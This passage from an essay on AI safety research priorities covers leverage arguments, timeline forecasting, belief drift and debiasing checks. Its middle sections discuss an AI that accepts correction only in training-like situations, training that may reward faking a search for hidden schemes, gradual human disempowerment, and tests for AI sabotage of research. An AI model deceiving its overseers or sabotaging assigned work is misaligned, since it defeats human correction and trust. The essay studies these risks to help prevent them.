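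He gave another reason to avoid doing a little more of what everyone already does. If existing methods could easily solve the remaining problems, they probably would have, so a different method may work better. This is a sensible presumption, but some of those problems may remain only because nobody has spent enough time on them. One critic of a later post by Wentworth complained that researchers sometimes declare trial and error hopeless when they have merely stopped at the first obstacle.

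People can also make trial and error work on a problem that looks unsuitable for it, for example by building a small model in which a hidden fault becomes visible. Wentworth agreed that this was one of the main ways forward and said it was why interpretability research was so valuable.

### How close might the close cases be?

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), Max Harms, the MIRI researcher who criticised Bentham's Bulldog's estimates, imagined a company with an AI system about as clever as a team of a thousand geniuses. The system seems to accept correction from the people in charge, but only in situations that resemble its training. The company is extremely cautious, and specialists study the system's thoughts. Harms asked whether the company could improve the system step by step until it accepted correction in all situations.

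Harms expected the attempt to fail and thought trying would be reckless. But he couldn't see why it had to fail, whereas Wentworth was sure it would. Harms estimated a 25% chance of disaster from sudden jumps in ability, 50% from deception or hidden problems, and 70% from confusion about what the company wants. He treated these risks as independent and multiplied the chances of avoiding each (0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3), which gave about an 11% chance of success.

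He described the figures as thinking out loud, but they illustrate what extra effort might do. If research reduced the 70% risk from confusion to 60%, the chance of success would rise from about 11% to 15%. That is a large gain for a modest improvement in one factor, assuming somebody knew how to make that improvement.

Wentworth replied that the company would learn much less from behavioural tests than Harms thought. Training rewards a system for sounding as if it has searched its own mind for hidden schemes, and faking that search might be easier than doing it. More generally, he thought that people who use something easy to measure as a sign of something hidden usually misunderstand how the two are related.

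Harms compared the problem to teaching algebra. A teacher can't see understanding directly, but she can set harder questions, leave the room, and ask for an essay on the principles. Each test the student passes is some evidence of understanding. Wentworth objects that the teacher may not know whether a test measures understanding at all. If so, more testing adds little, and his low estimate of leverage is right even when there is plenty of time. Researchers could partly settle this by training systems with known hidden goals and checking whether behavioural tests find them.

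### Slow loss of human influence

People may also neglect harms that build up slowly, because there seems to be time for somebody to fix them. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and five colleagues described one such harm as "gradual disempowerment". According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), they contrasted it with a sudden loss of control. In their scenario, AI systems become better than human experts in many connected areas of life. People gradually lose influence over the economy, government and other systems they depend on, without any AI system having to seize power.

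*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts this as an existential catastrophe only if people permanently lose any real say over civilisation's direction, meaning that they have no realistic way to regain it. This could happen even if people remained numerous and prosperous and officials kept their titles. Handing over tasks to machines, even many tasks, isn't enough.

The usual reason for giving this scenario low priority is that societies correct their mistakes. A commenter on Wentworth's essay gave examples of bad organisations failing and their members joining better ones: companies that cheat their customers lose them to competitors, voters remove bad governments, and people leave places that treat them badly, as East Germans did in 1989.

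All of these methods work because organisations need people. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which draws on Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments respond to citizens partly because they depend on citizens' work. If AI produces most of the wealth, governments will mostly tax AI instead of wages and have less reason to care what the public wants. The paper compares such governments to states that live on oil revenue.

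The paper claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this isn't true of Saudi citizens, many of whom receive generous benefits. They do have little say in how the country is run, so Saudi Arabia may be a better example of losing influence than of losing income. Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, although it was one before it found the oil.

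Trial and error can also miss slow harms. Wentworth gave the example of leaded petrol, which made engines run better. The damage to people took decades to become clear, at a scale no laboratory could have tested. A reader replied that the inventors knew lead was dangerous and sold the petrol for profit anyway. If so, early warnings aren't enough to prevent such harms either.

Christiano's account of how people might lose control is similar. In his scenario, police forces learn to make people feel safe instead of keeping them safe, and investors own shares in companies they no longer really direct. At first, people notice and correct some of these failures, but the work gradually becomes too complicated for humans to judge. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

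It is hard to tell how neglected the scenario has been. *Why do we need social singularity?* describes gradual accounts as a recent development and contrasts them with accounts of sudden takeover that go back to 2008. But Wentworth was already quoting Christiano's version in 2022, and later papers have studied particular causes and remedies. For example, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) looks at short-sighted policymaking. Publication dates don't show how many people have worked on a problem, or how many avoided it because they thought effort would achieve more elsewhere.

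Some people may also be right to give the scenario low priority. A researcher who knows how to test models may not know how to keep governments responsive, so her leverage there could be close to zero. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that gradual accounts tend to assume uninterrupted progress in AI, so her credence in the scenario should allow for the chance that progress stalls. But if she gives it 30% credence and assumes that economists and governments will deal with it, she should find out whether any of them are working on it.

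Waiting is especially risky here because people need influence to regain it. If public influence over government falls by 5% a year, it will halve in about fourteen years, and a reform that needs the support of a million voters today might then need two million. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* therefore recommends taxing AI use before governments lose their reason to listen to citizens. Legislators who act this early may well set the tax at the wrong level, since nobody knows how much revenue AI will generate. They can change it later, provided voters still have enough influence to make them.

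## How acting as if a scenario were true changes belief

A researcher who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will arrive early may still spend every working day preparing for it. She draws up schedules that end in four years and tells colleagues what they will need by then. None of this work is evidence about when AI will arrive. If her credence has risen to 30% a year later and she can't point to any news that explains the change, her planning may have caused it. This is belief drift, a gradual rise in credence caused by planning around a scenario rather than by evidence.

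### Accepting a claim without believing it

Philosophers distinguish between believing a claim and accepting it for a purpose. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), L. Jonathan Cohen treated belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise. A defence lawyer can decide to accept during the trial that her client is innocent, even though she can't simply decide to believe it.

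Michael Bratman argued in *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992) that what people accept can reasonably vary from one context to another, but what they believe should not. In an example close to one of Bratman's, a cautious homeowner planning building work takes the builder's highest estimate as the cost when she decides whether she can afford it. If a friend then offers her a bet on the final bill, she names a lower figure, even though her belief about the cost hasn't changed.

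A leverage argument gives a reason to accept a scenario, not to believe it. The researcher with two projects can accept that AI will arrive in four years when she chooses features for her monitoring tools. She shouldn't accept it when she decides whether to pay into a pension, because she thinks there is an 80% chance that timelines are long.

The argument also works only if her credence in short timelines stays at the level the evidence supports. She chose the tools because they came out ahead, 1.0 to 0.8. If working on them pushes that credence to 40%, the same calculation gives 2.0 to 0.6. The tools now look more than three times as good as the ten-year project, although she has learned nothing about either. When Yudkowsky warned that people who plan around convenient assumptions mentally leave reality, he was partly describing this shift from acceptance to belief.

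### Debaters who persuade themselves

The best evidence that arguing for a claim makes people believe it comes from student debating. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The organisers randomly assigned each debater to argue for or against a motion and gave everyone 15 minutes to prepare, without research. Just before the debate, the debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true, with a cash prize for accuracy. For a motion regretting the EU's freedom of movement, for example, the matching statement was about how many British people in a 2018 poll thought the Schengen Area did the UK more harm than good.

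Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, they were 7 percentage points apart, each more inclined to believe the facts that would help its own case. They also disagreed by 6 points about how likely their side was to win most of the debates in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference. When they divided money between charities, there was no clear gap between the groups before the debate and a small one afterwards.

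Hearing the other side for an hour didn't close the gap in factual beliefs, which was still 5 points. At the two online tournaments, the researchers asked again on the second day and found that about 80% of the gap remained. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. The gap in factual beliefs was smaller among the more experienced debaters, at about 4 points compared with 10 among the rest, but they were just as overconfident about their side's chances.

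The online tournaments' judges, who knew the debating world well, expected this bias and predicted a factual gap of 10 points. The actual gap was 8.

Part of the explanation is that the debaters searched harder for arguments on their own side. Before the online debates, they could think of 6.4 arguments on average, and only 2.8 of those favoured the other side. Because their sides had been assigned at random, this imbalance was almost no evidence about the motion, and they didn't fully allow for that. A safety researcher who spends a year working out what could happen if AI arrives early will likewise know many more arguments about early arrival than about late arrival, whichever is more likely.

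Schwardmann and colleagues registered their plans in advance and found the effect in both waves of data, but it was only about a fifth as large as the average in comparable laboratory studies. They suggest that journals may favour large effects and that laboratory researchers may pick unusually divisive topics. The effect also varied a lot between motions, so it could well differ from 7 points on a question about AI.

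### Writing against one's own opinion

Debaters enjoy arguing and are trying to win. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment on people who had neither motive, with 4,898 participants recruited through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most of the laboratories asked some of their students to write arguments for raising their own tuition fees, an increase few of them wanted.

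The experiment tested cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people feel discomfort when their actions conflict with their opinions and often relieve it by changing their opinions. Most versions of the theory predict less change when people had no choice about the action, because they have an excuse. The experimenters therefore reminded some students that they were free to refuse and simply told others to begin. A third group wrote about a different policy.

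| Group | Average rise in support for the policy, on a scale from 1 to 9 |
|---|---|
| Argued for it, reminded that they could refuse | 1.00 |
| Argued for it, told to begin | 0.97 |
| Wrote about something else | 0.47 |

Students who felt free to refuse changed their opinions no more than the others did, contrary to the best-known part of the theory. The 1983 experiment that this one was based on had reported a very large effect of that freedom, with ten students per group. But writing the arguments did make a difference of about half a point, though it took five minutes at most.

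Vaidis and colleagues can't say for certain why the students' opinions changed. The students may have resolved a conflict between their essay and their opinion, or they may have persuaded themselves by thinking of reasons to support the policy. They felt more conflicted than students who wrote about something else, but those who felt most conflicted ended up liking the policy less, which fits badly with the idea that discomfort drove the change.

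If the result carries over to research, researchers whose employers assign them a scenario may be as likely to drift toward believing it as those who choose one. The effect also appears limited, since students who had argued for higher fees still rated them only 2.6 out of 9 on average.

### Remembering what one said

People's beliefs can also shift because they change what they remember of the evidence, as Higgins and Rholes showed in a 1978 experiment. *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) describes how participants read an ambiguous account of a man's behaviour, then wrote a description of him for someone who they had heard either liked or disliked him. A typical passage, reprinted in Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2021), is about a man called Michael who rarely changes his mind, even when he should, which a writer can call either persistent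 or stubborn.

The participants wrote warmer descriptions for readers who liked the man. When they later tried to recall the original account, their memories were biased in the same direction as their descriptions, even if nobody asked them to recall it until two weeks had passed. Psychologists call this the "saying-is-believing" effect. Participants who expected to write a description but never wrote one showed no such bias.

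Several later studies also found this bias, although Higgins was an author of three of the five that Echterhoff and colleagues cite. In their own experiments, the bias depended on trust. It appeared when participants wrote for a member of their own group but not for an outsider, and it disappeared if they heard that the reader had failed to recognise the man from their description. In *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication*, Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins also produced the bias with outsiders when the audience was three outsiders who all agreed. Across their studies, the bias seemed to grow with the audience's expertise and unanimity.

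In a research community with a favourite scenario, researchers speak to an audience of experts who trust and agree with one another. Suppose an AI system completes a difficult programming task after a human has stepped in twice to help. A researcher describing the result to colleagues who expect advanced AI soon may leave out the help, because her colleagues are interested in what the system can do. A year later she may remember only that the system completed the task, and count the result as stronger evidence than it is.

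### From minutes to years

None of these experiments followed people for longer than a few weeks, and a research career lasts decades. Scaling the effect in proportion to time would be wrong, because the gap between the debaters' factual beliefs opened within 15 minutes and then did not grow during an hour of arguing.

The effect may be larger in research, because a debater gets a new motion every round, while a researcher may argue for the importance of the same scenario for years, to funders and students who reward her for being convincing. But it may also be smaller. The debaters were guessing at obscure statistics they had probably never thought about, while someone who has followed AI for years has more evidence in mind and should be harder to move. She also keeps receiving evidence, some of which will contradict her view.

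Suppose the effect is no larger than it was for the debaters. A 7-point gap between two sides is a shift of about 3.5 points for each. Near 50%, that multiplies the odds by about 1.15, and the same factor would raise a credence of 20% to about 22%. Few plans would change because of so small a shift, but some would. In the example of the two projects, the tools are the better choice if the researcher's credence in short timelines is above one in six. If she started at 15%, she would move to about 17% and switch to the wrong project.

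### Counting leverage twice

Belief can drift much further when people pass on the result of a leverage calculation as if it were a forecast, even if none of them is biased.

Suppose an adviser has 25% credence that AI will arrive early, and thinks effort matters three times as much if it does. She multiplies each credence by its leverage, which gives 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 for early arrival and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for everything else. She then rescales them to add up to one, so each becomes 50%. These are impact-weighted probabilities, which describe how much each scenario should count in planning, not how likely it is.

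The adviser tells a student that she treats early arrival as a 50% possibility, and the student takes this for a forecast. He has also heard that effort matters three times as much if AI arrives early, so he weights the 50% again and gets 75%. He repeats that figure to a friend, who also takes it for a forecast and weights it again.

| Person | Figure taken as the forecast | Figure after weighting | How much better a project for early arrival looks |
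|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 25% | 50% | No better |
| Student | 50% | 75% | 3 times as good |
| Friend | 75% | 90% | 9 times as good |

The friend now thinks work on later arrival is hardly worth doing, even though all three people did the multiplication correctly. The adviser's figures give that work exactly the same value as work on early arrival.

Each round multiplies the odds by the leverage ratio, so a ratio of three takes them from 1:3 to 1:1, then 3:1, then 9:1. To justify moving from 25% to 90%, someone would need evidence 27 times as likely to appear if AI is coming early as if it isn't. If effort mattered only one and a half times as much, three rounds would still raise 25% to 53%.

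The same thing can happen with dates. Suppose someone's median is 2035, but she follows Delaney's suggestion to plan around her 30% date, which is 2030, and tells her team to work towards that year. A new member who assumes that 2030 is her median and follows the same advice will plan for an even earlier year.

A listener can easily undo the mistake if they know that the figure includes leverage and what ratio was used. If the ratio was three, dividing even odds by three gives one to three, which is the original 25%. In conversation, people often leave out both facts.

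### Early dates and the same forecast

Ord thinks some apparent disagreement about timelines comes from this ambiguity. People who are worried or excited about AI often say the world could be transformed within a few years. They may not expect this, but they mention it because it would matter so much. More conservative people say it will more likely take ten or twenty years, and they mean plain probability, unweighted by importance or leverage. Both statements are true on Ord's own forecast.

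A community can talk constantly about advanced AI arriving early without believing that this is likely. A newcomer who mistakes the talk for a forecast will think it is likely, even though the speakers don't.

The best-known case is *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote. According to Ord, many news outlets reported it as a sharp prediction, though its authors meant it as an illustration. He expects some people to dismiss the authors, and perhaps the wider field, if 2027 passes uneventfully.

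One reader of Ord's essay asked why the scenario hadn't used a later year. The reader said that when it came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. The reader found it a little disingenuous to present the single most likely year, and thought 2028 to 2030 would have kept the warning relevant for longer.

One co-author replied that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Kokotajlo changed his mind when the draft was nearly finished, and moving everything back a year would have taken a lot of work. They used his dates because the scenario was supposed to represent his view, and they thought one person's judgement would work better than a committee's. The others found 2027 plausible enough. The co-author thought a story could fairly use the most likely year if it fell between about the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the writers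 were open about it. In hindsight, the co-author thought it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between Kokotajlo's and the others'. The reader wasn't fully persuaded, and recalled that Kokotajlo's median had already been 2028 when he began.

Another participant defended the choice by comparing it to planning a project. Someone may expect a job to take six months but describe only four months of work when listing the steps, because the other two months allow for delays they can't specify in advance. By this comparison, the 2027 story left out unexpected delays, and the later medians allowed for some. Suppose a story has four steps, each with a 75% chance of happening on time. The version with no delays has only a 32% chance, but that is at least three times the chance of any other version. The reader replied that a forecaster who expects delays should include them in the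 expected course of events.

The same defender also argued that if a serious danger may arrive much sooner than people think, it is worth warning them even when the chance is below 50%. This is a reasonable leverage argument. But the percentile rule gives little guidance about which year to choose, because Kokotajlo's forecast is so broad that a story set in 2040 might also satisfy the rule. The single most likely year in his current forecast is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that AI will match top human experts by then.

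Kokotajlo spent months working on a detailed story about 2027, and his own forecast moved later during that time, so the episode doesn't show that planning around a date makes people believe in it. He may be unusual, since he publishes his full probability distributions and revises them in public. Readers who knew only the story's title had no distribution to compare it with, so they were probably at greater risk than he was of coming to believe in the date.

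### The case for planning concretely

If Greenblatt is right that people reason better about situations close to their own, that would be a reason to accept some risk of drift in belief. He expects several benefits from what he calls "near mode" thinking, mostly because it reduces cognitive biases, though he doesn't list them.

A researcher who plans for 2029, rather than for "advanced AI, some day", has to ask which companies will monitor their systems, which employees will read the alerts at night, and who, if anyone, has the authority to switch a system off. A specific plan also gives other people something to criticise. The participant who compared *AI 2027* to a project schedule argued similarly that a step-by-step account can be easier for others to follow and improve than a single estimate that includes allowances for delay.

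A story with specific dates is also useful because it can turn out to be wrong. If AI systems do most of a company's programming by a certain month in the story, people can check whether this happened and revise their forecasts. A vague expectation of rapid progress is harder to test because almost any news is consistent with it.

Each detail added to a scenario makes it easier to imagine but less likely to come true. A researcher who can describe the control room, the engineer on duty and the argument with the manager may feel that the scenario is probable. Experiments on self-persuasion suggest that writing such a story for a sympathetic audience will strengthen that feeling.

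These benefits come from planning concretely rather than assuming early dates. Someone planning for 2040 can also name institutions and set out steps, although more of her details will be wrong. Greenblatt's argument therefore supports detailed planning better than it supports a higher credence in short timelines, and he doesn't claim it supports a higher credence.

### How to tell drift from learning

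A rise in someone's credence in early AI isn't by itself evidence that planning for early AI changed their belief. Ord cites a chart in which the average forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, fell from about 50 years until artificial general intelligence to about 5 within five years. In surveys of AI researchers, forecasts became about 30% shorter between 2022 and 2023. Most of those people weren't organising their careers around early arrival, and AI systems had improved very quickly, so planning is unlikely to explain much of the change.

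Credence can even rise because time has passed. Suppose that in 2021 someone gave AI a 10% chance of arriving within five years and a 25% chance of arriving in the five years after that. If it hasn't arrived by 2026, her credence in its arriving within the next five years should be 0.25 ÷ 0.90, or about 28%, which is nearly triple the 10% she gave in 2021, even though she hasn't revised her forecast.

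A better sign of drift is that people's beliefs move towards whichever scenario they are planning for. If researchers preparing for early arrival and researchers on ten-year projects are learning from the same news, their timelines should move in the same direction, though perhaps by different amounts. If the first group's timelines get shorter while the second group's get longer, at least one group is probably responding to its own plans.

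Another sign is that people respond only to news that favors one side. Suppose a researcher with 20% credence in early arrival is waiting for a new AI model, which is equally likely to impress or disappoint her. If she would move to 26% when impressed and 14% when disappointed, her average credence afterwards is still 20%, as it should be. If she would move to 26% when impressed but stay at 20% when disappointed, her average is 23%, so even before seeing the model, she can expect her credence to rise. Observers need to watch how she responds to disappointing models, because a run of impressive ones would also raise an unbiased researcher's credence each time.

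An experiment could more directly separate the effect of planning from the effect of learning. Workshop organisers could give everyone the same reading, then randomly assign participants to spend a week planning for either early or late arrival. Before and after that week, participants would forecast results that will be known soon, such as next year's benchmark scores. If the effect were as large as the one on debaters' factual beliefs, and each person answered one question, the organisers would need about 450 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is about two-fifths of the field's full-time workers, although asking each person several questions would reduce the number needed.

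A gap between the groups' forecasts might still reflect something real that the planners discovered during the week. To check, the organisers could have the groups share everything they had found and forecast again. If the gap closed, it probably came from information that only one group had. If it stayed open, as it did among the debaters after an hour of hearing both sides, drift would be the better explanation.

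## Checks on a single leverage argument

A researcher choosing a project, or a grant-maker judging one, can check a leverage argument in seven steps:

1. Write down the credence in the scenario and the leverage in it as two separate numbers.
2. List every act-as-if assumption the plan depends on. Give each one a probability, supposing that the scenario happens and that the assumptions above it on the list are true.
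3. Use marginal leverage, leaving out what other people will do anyway.
4. Calculate the break-even leverage, the figure at which the plan is worth exactly as much as the best alternative.
5. Ask whether the conclusion would survive if one's skills were different.
6. State in advance what would end the plan.
7. When describing the plan to anyone, give the plain forecast beside the planning assumption.

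The estimates should come before the break-even figure, because someone who already knows that she needs a leverage of 5 will find it hard to give an honest estimate of 2.5.

### One case through all seven steps

Suppose a researcher is choosing between two projects that would each take two years. She could build tests that show whether an AI system is sabotaging the research people ask it to do. The tests would matter only if AI arrives early, which here means that AI systems do most AI research within four years. Or she could train inspectors for a future AI regulator, which would matter only if AI arrives later. She has heard that effort matters four times as much if AI arrives early.

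She writes down a credence of 25% and a leverage of 4 for early arrival, and a credence of 75% and a leverage of 1 for later arrival. The tests are worth 0.25 × 4 = 1.0 and the inspectors 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so the tests score higher. Because the two numbers are separate, a forecaster can dispute the 25% without knowing anything about testing, and an engineer can dispute only the 4.

Next, she asks what else would have to be true for the tests to do any good. A company would have to use them on its most capable system before relying on that system's research. She had taken this for granted, but now gives it a 60% chance if AI arrives early, based on how companies have treated similar tests. That lowers the value of the tests to 0.25 × 0.6 × 4 = 0.6.

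She should also look for assumptions she doesn't need, because a long list of them can make a sound plan look hopeless. She wrote that the company would have to publish the results. But the tests would still be useful if only its engineers saw them, so she crosses out that assumption.

Her figure of 4 covered everything the tests could achieve. She makes some calls and learns that two other teams are building similar tests. She thinks they would achieve 1.5 of the 4 units without her, so her marginal leverage is 2.5. Even if she had found nobody else, she should probably have lowered the 4 a little to allow for the optimizer's curse.

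| Stage | Value of the tests | Value of the inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| First figures | 0.25 × 4 = 1.0 | 0.75 |
| After listing assumptions | 0.25 × 0.6 × 4 = 0.6 | 0.75 |
| After switching to marginal leverage | 0.25 × 0.6 × 2.5 = 0.375 | 0.75 |
| For a colleague with three times the effect | 0.25 × 0.6 × 7.5 = 1.125 | 0.75 |

To match the inspectors, the tests would need a leverage of 0.75 ÷ (0.25 × 0.6) = 5. Before she noticed the assumption about the company, the break-even figure was only 3, so 4 looked like more than enough. Her corrected estimate of 2.5 is half of what she needs, so she doesn't have to settle whether it should be 2 or 3.5. If it had been 4.8, a few more phone calls might have changed her decision.

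Either correction alone would have reversed the ranking. The tests are worth 0.6 with the assumption and the original leverage, and 0.625 with the lower leverage and no assumption.

The figures so far are for a typical safety researcher. Suppose a colleague has spent years looking for sabotage in software and would achieve three times as much by building the tests. His work on them would be worth 1.125, so he should build them, even though he agrees with her about the 25% and the 60%. It is fine for his conclusion to depend on his skills, as long as his credences would be the same if he had different ones.

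He also needs to ask what his skills would add to the other project. If he would be 1.5 times as good as a typical researcher at training inspectors, both projects would be worth 1.125 to him.

A grant-maker can use the same step to catch suspicious convergence among applicants. If five applicants with different specialities each claim that their own has the highest leverage for a typical worker, at most one is right.

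The researcher and her colleague should write down what would change their plans. With the other figures unchanged, she should switch to the tests if her credence in early arrival rises above 40%. Her colleague should stop building them if his credence falls below about 18%, or if the chance that a company uses them falls below 40%.

A probability is a poor stopping rule by itself, because he could keep his estimate at 19% for years by explaining away each piece of unwelcome news. He should tie it to an event other people can observe. For example, he could write that if no company has agreed to try the tests by next June, he will lower the 60% to 30% and look for other work.

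His thresholds will change as he makes progress. After a year, he needs only one more to get the full benefit of the tests. If a year spent on inspectors would achieve half as much as two years, he should finish the tests unless his credence in early arrival has fallen below 10%. He is comparing what he could do with the next year, not trying to justify the year he has already spent.

Finally, he has to tell people about the plan without misleading them. "I'm working on four-year timelines" sounds like a forecast. He could say instead that he puts early arrival at 25% and is preparing for it because he would achieve far more in that case. His impact-weighted probability of early arrival is 1.125 ÷ (1.125 + 0.75), or 60%. Someone who hears only the 60% may mistake it for a forecast and weight it by his leverage a second time.

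### Evidence for considering the opposite

No trial seems to have tested this whole procedure. The best-studied technique that resembles part of it is asking people to think about how they could be wrong.

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Some participants were told to consider the opposite of what they believed, while others saw material that made the opposite possibility more obvious. Both approaches reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

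That fits the experiments on legal disputes, where a reminder to be neutral made little difference but listing the weaknesses in one's own case seemed to help a lot. So a researcher checking her leverage should write down specific reasons why the tests might achieve less than she thinks, not just resolve to be objective.

The technique may also help with figures people hear from others. The first number people hear tends to pull their own estimates towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts were less influenced by such a number after listing arguments against it. The researcher in the example had heard that effort matters four times as much if AI arrives early, and might never have considered 2.5 if she hadn't looked for reasons to doubt the 4.

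The effect can be small, though. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* reports an experiment on business purchasing. People who had seen a high anchor put their likelihood of using a supplier again at 73.5% on average, while those who also considered the opposite put it at 68.2%. The difference is about 0.3 standard deviations and is statistically significant only on a one-sided test. Considering the opposite made no clear difference to how people rated the supplier's service.

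### Evidence for training in probability

Better evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, when volunteers forecast 199 world events. In the first year, the team randomly assigned some volunteers to 45 minutes of probability training. The training taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias.

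The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible ones. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. These are the average scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question's life:

| Group | No training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone, year 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
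| Working in teams, year 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Working alone, year 2 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Working in teams, year 2 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Training cut the error score by about a tenth, from 0.40 to 0.36. Someone who gave the correct answer to every yes-or-no question the same probability would score 0.40 if that probability were about 55%, and 0.36 if it were about 58%. The gain is modest but worthwhile for 45 minutes of training, and it lasted for months.

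Working in a team helped more than training did. Team members shared news and criticised one another's reasoning, so the researcher would probably gain more from showing her seven steps to a colleague than from going through them twice by herself.

Another kind of training tested on the first-year volunteers taught them to imagine more possible futures and use decision trees. It improved their forecasts, but less than probability training did. AI safety researchers already write many detailed scenarios, so they may gain more from practice at estimating how often things happen.

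When forecasters said they were 100% certain during the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right in only about 70% of cases. The researcher should therefore list even the assumptions she feels sure of.

Because the team could score all these forecasts, the experiment supports training people to estimate credences and the chances of specific assumptions. It provides much less evidence about estimates of leverage.

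### Does the training carry over to real decisions?

Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, reviewed 54 randomised trials of training for students, with 10,941 participants. On average, training reduced cognitive bias by 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39), so the average trained student did better than about 60% of untrained students. But every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, and the test tasks were mostly similar to those in the training. According to the University of Queensland (2025), training students on a range of biases helped most.

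Few researchers have checked whether the benefits of training people to avoid cognitive biases last or carry over to other situations. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found only 12 studies that measured the effects at least two weeks later, and just one of these tested whether people made better decisions in a realistic setting unrelated to the training. They concluded that there wasn't enough evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life.

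*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) reports a more encouraging result from a study of 290 graduate business students. The students played a detective game for 80 to 100 minutes that let them practice looking for evidence against their own theories and gave them personal feedback. Days or weeks after playing, some students had to decide in an ordinary class whether a racing team should compete despite a risk of engine failure. Others made the same decision before playing the game.

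The exercise was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Its data showed that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold, but students could see this clearly only by comparing two graphs. Of the untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the trained ones. Trained students were therefore about 19% less likely to race, not 29% as printed in the 2019 abstract. The students chose their own training sessions, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for grades, experience and several other differences.

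Most of the trained students still made the wrong choice. Someone who has learned to look for contrary evidence can easily miss some of it, and so can someone following a list of checks.

The remaining steps are only advice, since no trial seems to have tested whether people choose better projects when they calculate break-even leverage, imagine having different skills, write down stopping rules for a leverage argument, or state their forecast beside their planning assumption. The break-even arithmetic is correct, but people might still use bad estimates or ignore the answer. Grant-makers have even less evidence to go on, because researchers have paid more attention to the harm bias does to organisations' decisions than to reducing it (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2025, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*).

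Part of the procedure would be easy to test. Experimenters could give people invented cases with enough information to work out which project is better, and ask a random half of the participants to follow the seven steps. If 60% of people choose correctly without the steps and 75% with them, about 300 participants would give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment wouldn't show whether the steps help people estimate leverage in real cases, where nobody knows the right figure.

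### Time

How long a check should take depends on how much is at stake. In the example, the researcher would have lost 0.375 units by mistakenly choosing the tests. If she thought a check had a one in ten chance of preventing a mistake of that size, it would be worth 0.0375 units, or 5% of the value of training the inspectors. That would justify about five weeks of checking on a two-year project, or half a day on a two-week task.

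Grant-makers have less time for each decision. Checking 200 applications a year for half a day each would take 100 working days, and experienced grant-makers are already scarce. A grant-maker could start with a rough break-even calculation based on the applicant's own figures. If the applicant claims a leverage of 4 and the project would need 20 to break even, the grant-maker can stop there. They can save the full procedure for large grants where the claimed leverage is close to break-even.

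### Gaming the numbers

People using this procedure can still adjust several figures slightly to get the answer they want. If the researcher were attached to the tests, she could raise her credence from 25% to 30%, the chance that a company uses them from 60% to 75%, and her leverage from 2.5 to 3.2. The tests would then be worth 0.72 and the inspectors 0.70. The completed list would make this result look more careful than her original argument.

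Making the estimates before calculating the break-even figure reduces the temptation to adjust them, but she can still change them later. She could give a colleague a dated copy of the first version, so that she has to explain any changes. She could also ask someone who doesn't know which project she prefers to estimate the chance that a company would use the tests.

Applicants have a stronger incentive to game the procedure because they want the money. If a funder announces that projects need a leverage of at least 5, many applicants will claim a figure just above 5. The funder can instead ask for facts that help it make its own estimate, such as who else is doing the work and which companies have agreed to use the results.

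Stopping rules are easy to game as well. A rule such as "I will stop if the evidence turns against early arrival" lets the researcher decide what counts as evidence. A rule based on one named event is harder to game, but it may make her stop for a trivial reason, such as a company signing an agreement in July instead of June. She could redo the whole calculation when the event occurs instead of automatically stopping.

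### When checking becomes timidity

The checks can also be unfair to unusual plans, because people tend to look for hidden assumptions in surprising proposals but not in familiar ones. In the example, the researcher found an assumption behind the tests but never asked what training inspectors depended on. If there is a 50% chance that any government will set up a regulator to employ the inspectors, training them is worth 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, the same as building the tests.

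She should therefore put both projects through the first three steps before comparing them. She should do the same with the option of staying in her current job, which can look safe just because nobody has written down the assumptions behind it.

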